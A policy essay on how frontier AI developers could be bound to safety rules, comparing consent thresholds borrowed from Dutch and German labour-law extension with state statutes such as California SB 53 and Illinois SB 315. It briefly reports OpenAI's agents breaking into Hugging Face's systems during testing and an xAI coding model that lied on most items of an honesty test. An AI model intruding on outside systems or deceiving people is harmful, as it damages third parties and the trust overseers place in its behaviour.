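Among five firms, the old German threshold and both Dutch ones require the same three signatures, so choosing 60 per cent over 55 would have no effect. Among three firms, even a two-thirds rule requires no more signatures than a rule of one half. Dutch road haulage has 7,132 employers, and if the law counted firms, raising the threshold from 55 to 60 per cent there would require 357 more signatures.

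The Dutch check for weak or uneven support, which covers support between 55 and 60 per cent, would also never apply with five equal firms, because their support would jump from 40 to 60 per cent. Eight equal firms would also skip the band, going from 50 to 62.5 per cent, as would 13, going from 53.8 to 61.5. With seven, four signatures would fall within it, at 57 per cent. Whether the minister had to examine uneven support would therefore depend on how many companies the industry contained.

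A 60 per cent threshold also gives less assurance among a handful of AI developers than among hundreds of employers. When hundreds of hauliers of different sizes accept a wage scale, their consent is some evidence that an ordinary haulier can afford it. If three rich AI companies accept an expensive testing regime, that is little evidence that a fourth with a fraction of their budget can afford it.

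### Which developers belong in the denominator

Seven of the eight large developers, or 87.5 per cent, support the GPAI safety chapter. That share would clear every threshold described so far. If the reference group also included five Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent, support would drop to seven out of 13, or about 54 per cent, because none of them has signed.

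| Reference group | Signed | Total | Share | Result at the Dutch thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Eight US and European developers | 7 | 8 | 87.5% | Qualifies |
| The same eight and five Chinese developers | 7 | 13 | 53.8% | Refused unless circumstances are special |
| The same 13, with Cohere and IBM | 9 | 15 | 60.0% | Qualifies |

(The Dutch minister counts workers, so this borrows only the percentages.)

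Cohere and IBM have signed the full code. Including them brings the share to exactly 60 per cent, although no developer has changed its position. There are reasonable arguments for and against including them. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which favours a short list. Cohere has published a safety policy, but METR notes that it emphasises risks in particular fields of use more than catastrophic risks.

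The White House accord has the same problem at a higher threshold, two-thirds. Five of the eight developers signed it, which is too few. Nvidia also signed, and although it is best known for chips, it has published a frontier safety policy. If Nvidia counts as a developer, six of nine have signed, exactly two-thirds. But Nvidia sells chips to the other companies, so its interest in the terms may differ from theirs.

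In the EU, the Chinese developers have a good claim to be counted if they offer their models there, because the AI Act's duties then apply to them. Binding them without counting them would repeat the problem in the Deliveroo case. A consistent rule would count every developer that the extension would bind, and no others.

That rule still lets the drafters choose the scope. According to Nolan, the American framework reportedly covers closed models but not open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. An agreement with this scope would exclude many Chinese releases from both the consent count and the duties. It would be easier to extend but would not cover the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that she says worry Washington most.

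A statute could set the boundary by measurable capability or by the computing power used in training. The EU already uses training compute to decide which models it presumes to pose systemic risk. Under the American order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, through a benchmarking process that may be classified. That may suit a voluntary review of dangerous capabilities, but it would be a bad basis for extension, because a holdout could not check the denominator or predict whether it would be bound. The ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework so that Congress could use it to draft legislation.

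### Revenue, users and computing power

Counting consent by firm gives a small developer the same weight as Google. Labour law avoids this by counting employees, but headcount is a poor measure of an AI developer's importance because a small team with enough computing power can train a very capable model. Revenue, users and computing power are more plausible units, but each has its own measurement problem.

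Revenue from frontier AI is hard to separate from a company's other revenue. Most of Alphabet's and Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so their audited group totals would exaggerate their share of frontier AI. An "annualised" figure, which multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve, is no substitute for audited accounts and can become outdated within weeks. User counts depend on whether seeing an AI answer in a search engine is defined as using a model, and they include a person with accounts at three companies three times.

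Computing power is the measure most closely tied to the danger that a safety agreement tries to control, but developers rent much of it from one another. Anthropic has deals for computing power with Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Nolan. Crediting capacity to its owner would give some of Anthropic's weight to Amazon and Google, while crediting it to the user would require access to confidential contracts. Counting only past training runs avoids this problem, but gives no weight to a developer that is about to start its first large run.

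The choice of unit can decide the result. The invented industry below has five developers, and each column adds up to 100 per cent.

| Developer | Revenue | Users | Computing power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| E | 5% | 5% | 10% |

A and B together have 70 per cent of revenue and 60 per cent of users, so an agreement between them would meet a 60 per cent threshold by either unit. It would fail by computing power, of which they have 45 per cent, and by number of firms, since they are two of the five. A rival agreement between C, D and E would fail by revenue and users but pass by number of firms. By computing power it would have 55 per cent, inside the Dutch middle band. Each side would have good reason to insist on the unit that favoured it, and everyone would know in advance which unit that was. In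 an industry of thousands of firms, few could predict how a change of unit would affect them.

### When one firm has a veto

A firm is pivotal in a group of signatories if the group meets the threshold with it but not without it. A firm has a veto if it is pivotal in every group that meets the threshold. Under a rule of "at least 60 per cent", a firm has a veto when its share is more than 40 per cent, because the others together hold less than 60 per cent.

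If consent is counted by revenue, A has a veto. It cannot extend an agreement alone, but it can do so with B, with C, or with D and E together. A and C have exactly 60 per cent between them, so those two could bind the other three.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. To calculate it, one lists every group that meets the threshold, counts how often each firm is pivotal, and divides each firm's count by the total for all firms. In this industry 13 groups reach 60 per cent, and A is pivotal in all of them. The five firms are pivotal 21 times in total, so A's index is 13 divided by 21, or 62 per cent.

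| Developer | Share of revenue | Power at 60% | Power at two-thirds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 45% | 62% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 14% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| E | 5% | 5% | 0% |

At a 60 per cent threshold, B has no more power than C despite having far more revenue, because A can reach the threshold with either of them. Raising the threshold to two-thirds stops A and C from binding the others by themselves, but A keeps its veto. E then loses all influence, because every group that reaches the threshold with E would also reach it without E.

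A higher threshold therefore protects small firms less than it appears to. It can require wider support, but it also makes it easier for a large firm to veto an agreement. A firm needs a share of more than 40 per cent to do so under a 60 per cent rule, but only more than a third under a two-thirds rule. In farming, a large co-operative with a bloc vote can have similar power.

The index treats every combination of signatories as equally likely, but companies do not sign at random. Meta and Microsoft, for instance, were on opposite sides of the last three AI texts. The index describes the voting rule, so it is useful for choosing a rule before anyone knows which agreement will come up. Predicting a particular count would require knowing the companies' commercial ties and their views of the text.

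### No union and no vote for the public

In labour law, employers negotiate with a union whose interests oppose theirs, so the agreement is at least a compromise between the two sides, though it may be bad for outsiders. Frontier developers that write a safety agreement have no comparable opponent. They all save money if the tests are easy, so even unanimous consent would mainly show that they find the terms acceptable, and would be weak evidence that the terms make anyone safer.

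The GPAI Code was a partial exception, because independent experts wrote it in a process that involved many kinds of organisations. The six companies that signed the White House accord settled its text with the administration, without a similar process. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the wider industry.

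Developers' employees could partly take the union's place. They know the systems and may learn of dangers before anyone else. In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and they complained that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. A union could protect people who raise such concerns. But employees may also own shares in the company, and it is easier for them to agree to demand higher pay than to demand that a model be delayed. A union may also side with the biggest employers, as the allegations in the Pennington case suggest.

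The people most exposed to a failure may have no relationship with the developer. During tests of an unreleased model, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face has since signed the Paris Call, but hospitals, water companies and their customers are not among the signatories. US farm law has a similar gap, since shoppers cannot vote on an order that raises the price of fruit, but the gap is more serious when the agreement is meant to protect the people who have no vote.

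Future competitors have no vote either. In August 2026 four senior Google researchers, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, founded an AI company, Discovery Loop. If the large developers had concluded an agreement in July and a government had extended it, the new company would have faced rules it could not have helped write. New Dutch hauliers are in the same position, but a haulier can start with a few lorries, whereas there are so few frontier developers that one new entrant could change the whole market. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers already fear that safety frameworks will entrench the leading companies, and the evidence on small firms from Portugal and South Africa gives them some reason for concern.

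### Competitors abroad and a changing industry

A Dutch extension binds almost all the firms that compete for domestic haulage contracts, so it can prevent most underbidding. An extension by the United States or the EU could regulate models sold there but could not stop a developer in China from training a more dangerous one. It would have even less control over open-weight models, which people can copy once they are released. Domestic developers would then bear the cost of the agreement while some of their competitors did not, which is what extension is meant to prevent.

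A government that controls access to a large market has some influence abroad, as the EU's rules for foreign developers show, but otherwise it depends on other governments. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. Officials from the two countries discussed a mechanism in September for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not in operation in November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

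Firms also enter and leave frontier AI faster than they do haulage or fruit growing. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told AP that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". Dutch law allows ordinary provisions to be extended for at most two years, which would cover 13 generations if a new one arrived every eight weeks. A company could join or leave the frontier several times in that period.

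Mergers would change the count even if no developer changed its mind. Four of the eight developers in the first table have signed the Paris Call. If two of the other four merged, support would rise from 50 to 57 per cent, and if two signatories merged, it would fall to 43 per cent. A change of chief executive could also matter. Jensen Huang signed the White House accord as Nvidia's chief executive, and by mid-November VOA was describing him as its former chief executive. A law on extension would have to make clear that the company had consented, so that a successor could not treat the signature as a personal promise.

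### A second vote, capped weights and short expiry

A separate vote for affected parties would answer the objection that developers are judging their own rules. An agreement would need enough support among developers and a majority on a panel of people who bear the risks. The panel might include operators of hospitals and power grids, consumer groups and citizens chosen by lot. Separate votes have precedents, such as the one cherry processors have alongside growers.

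The panel would be hard to choose. Hospital operators can name representatives, but the general public has no association that could do so, and whoever appoints its representatives would have much of the power. A veto also has limited use. If the developers offer a weak agreement and the law provides no alternative, the panel may accept it because it seems better than no rule. The panel would be stronger if it could propose changes and require the developers to respond publicly. In the United States an official would still need to control the agreement's content, because consent from both producers and miners did not save the labour rules of the 1935 coal act.

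Capping each firm's weight is simpler. Suppose no developer in the invented industry may count for more than 25 points. A then drops from 45 points to 25, and the industry's total drops from 100 to 80. The other four have 55 of the 80 points, or 69 per cent, so A no longer has a veto. A and C can no longer bind the others on their own, because together they have only half the points.

But A and B together have 50 of the 80 points, or 62.5 per cent, so the cap on each firm does not stop them from binding everyone else. If the law also required most firms to sign, A and B would need at least one of the smaller three. This double test resembles the Swiss rule for labour agreements. For it to work, the law would have to treat companies under common control as one firm, because otherwise a large developer could gain votes by splitting itself into subsidiaries.

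Short extensions would deal with changes in membership. Each might last six months, after which the government would count again and include any new developers. Recounting eight or even 15 firms takes little work compared with surveying every worker in an industry, so the Dutch practice of prolonging an extension without new figures would be hard to justify here.

Each expiry would also give a pivotal developer another chance to demand weaker terms. Some safety measures take longer than six months to produce benefits, so a developer may be reluctant to build a secure testing facility if the duty to use it could lapse within months. The law could reduce both problems by keeping the existing duties in force for a fixed period while the recount takes place, and by letting a new developer trigger an early review. The early review would give entrants a say soon after they arrived, although they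 would have to comply in the meantime.

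## Binding every large AI developer by statute, without counting consent

A legislature can avoid counting consent by writing the duties itself and applying them to every developer above a fixed size. California, New York and Illinois have done this, basing much of the content on what leading developers already did voluntarily. By contrast, Article 56(9) of the EU AI Act allows common rules only if the voluntary code fails.

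California's legislators were open about copying industry practice. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they found that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A bill in the New York State Senate (2026) repeated the finding almost word for word. The state legislators treated such wide adoption as a reason to make reporting compulsory, whereas Germany's labour ministry might have counted it as support.

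### Size in place of consent

The three laws use the same definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total. The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

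This test needs no denominator, and it does not matter how much of a company's revenue comes from AI. A developer can tell from its own records whether it is covered, without knowing who its competitors are or what they have signed.

The revenue test leaves a gap. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $40 million in sales could train one of the world's most powerful models without counting as a large frontier developer. It would have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. In all three states, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so an attorney general could not use them against the start-up even if it failed to report an incident.

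Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which models exceed the computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These were estimates that depended partly on what developers disclosed, so the true number may have been higher. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered.

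Smaller models could be dangerous too, as Governor Gavin Newsom argued when he vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The EU can designate such models individually. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make any change.

### What large developers must do

In each state, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The laws define this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous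 capabilities, reduces the risks and protects its models from theft.

The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security information from what it publishes, but must explain why.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
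|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and a share of the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

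All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's start date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

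Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate both in these states and nationwide. People in other states are therefore affected by rules made by legislators they cannot vote for, as out-of-state buyers of California raisins were in the 1940s.

### Which promises became law

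CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. Four measures appear in all nine texts: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. A developer that had kept its Seoul promises was already doing most of what the core of the state laws required, but the laws added penalties for stopping. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois went beyond the Seoul commitments.

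The most demanding promise, the Seoul signatories' pledge to withhold any model that posed unacceptable risks, stayed voluntary. An earlier version of the RAISE Act contained a similar duty, but legislators removed it. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find security flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have ordered the company to do so.

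States were less consistent about requiring outside evaluation. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for it after fierce opposition, California's added one in July 2025 and later removed it, and Illinois kept its annual audit. Developers cannot formally veto a statute, but they can still lobby, and CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed while those that followed industry practice became law.

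Companies also decide much of what their frameworks contain. An extended agreement would bind a firm that had not signed to terms its competitors had chosen, whereas the state laws let each firm write its own terms and penalise it for breaking them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives an example from August 2025, before SB 53 applied. xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. California's attorney general could now take such a dispute to court.

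A developer can reduce this risk by promising less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 that was much thinner than its existing voluntary policy and contained no binding safeguards. She advocates stronger rules, but also cites Dean Ball's opposing view that SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define them. That is a good reason to keep test methods out of a statute, but not to let each company choose its own level of acceptable risk.

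The penalties are also small. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of it.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override all three laws. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt them, but neither step repealed a state law.

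In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, the draft would have adopted the same core duties as state laws and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The White House accord of September is voluntary, so it does not displace the state laws.

The states have partly prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer can comply by following equivalent federal rules that the state has designated, but only if those rules also require independent audits. Congress could still preempt the Illinois law without requiring audits.

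### Private auditors under SB 813

California gave private bodies a limited role through SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The companies being assessed may pay these auditors, but the amount cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an auditor or ending its designation.

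No developer has to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" and the first of its kind in the country, although CSIS had already reported that Virginia and Connecticut had adopted similar models. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

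An earlier version of the bill would have given private bodies more power. The attorney general would have designated organisations to certify AI models against requirements those organisations had set, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued a certified developer for an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions.

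Unlike extension, the final law does not turn private terms into duties for other developers. Engineers from competing AI companies must take part in working groups alongside safety experts, but these groups only advise the agency, which sets the criteria. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois might choose an auditor that California has designated, but Illinois does not require it to.

### One developer and three routes

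Developer F, which has not signed any industry agreement, trained its latest model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $600 million last year. It does not want outside auditors to see its work, but its five competitors think every developer should have an annual audit.

| | Extension | Direct statute | Voluntary accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The competitors, subject to an official's approval | Legislators | The competitors, perhaps with a government |
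| Whose refusal can stop it | Enough developers to keep support below the threshold, or the official | A majority in either chamber or, usually, the governor | Each developer can refuse only for itself |
| How it changes | A new agreement, count and approval | An amendment, or agency rules where the statute allows them | The signatories revise it or leave |
| What F can challenge | The count, the scope, the official's review and the terms | Whether it is covered, whether it broke the law and whether the law is valid | Little, because nothing binds F |

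If an extension law requires 60 per cent of firms to consent, F's competitors have enough support, with five of six developers, or 83 per cent. F could argue that three foreign developers selling in the same market also belong in the count. If a court agreed, support would drop to five of nine, or 56 per cent, and F would escape the audit along with every other holdout. F could also argue that the official had let its competitors make law, or that the agreement violated its rights to speech or property.

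F exceeds both size thresholds in the Illinois law, so from 2028 it must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor the necessary documents and publish a redacted report. The law applies regardless of how many developers consent, so F could not object that its competitors had outvoted it. It could still bring a constitutional claim about speech or trade secrets, or argue that federal law had displaced the state law.

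If the competitors only sign an accord, F can carry on as before. F might have an antitrust claim if the signatories used the accord to restrict competition. The signatories pay for audits that F avoids, which makes their commitment harder to sustain. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

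### Knowledge, resistance and vetoes

Supporters of a consent threshold can argue that developers know which tests work and what they cost. A company that has signed an agreement can hardly claim its terms are impossible to meet, and it has a reason to help the government enforce them against competitors. An agreement may also be quicker to revise than a statute. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, but the first audits are not due until after January 2028, and developers may have released several new generations of models by then.

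But legislators can use the industry's knowledge without giving it a veto. California copied existing practice in SB 53 and will consult engineers under SB 813. New York's law lets a state office add reporting and publication requirements, so the legislature will not have to vote on some changes.

A statute also denies a large developer the veto it could have under a consent threshold. Legislators answer to voters, including people who might be harmed by a model they have never used. A new company can read its future duties before it enters the market, whereas an extended agreement might expire or change before the company's first model is ready. But F and its competitors have to accept rules from legislators who may understand the technology less well than they do and may set different deadlines in each state.

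Under a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could have met one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency. Either agreement would have changed how that developer complied but not what other developers had to do.
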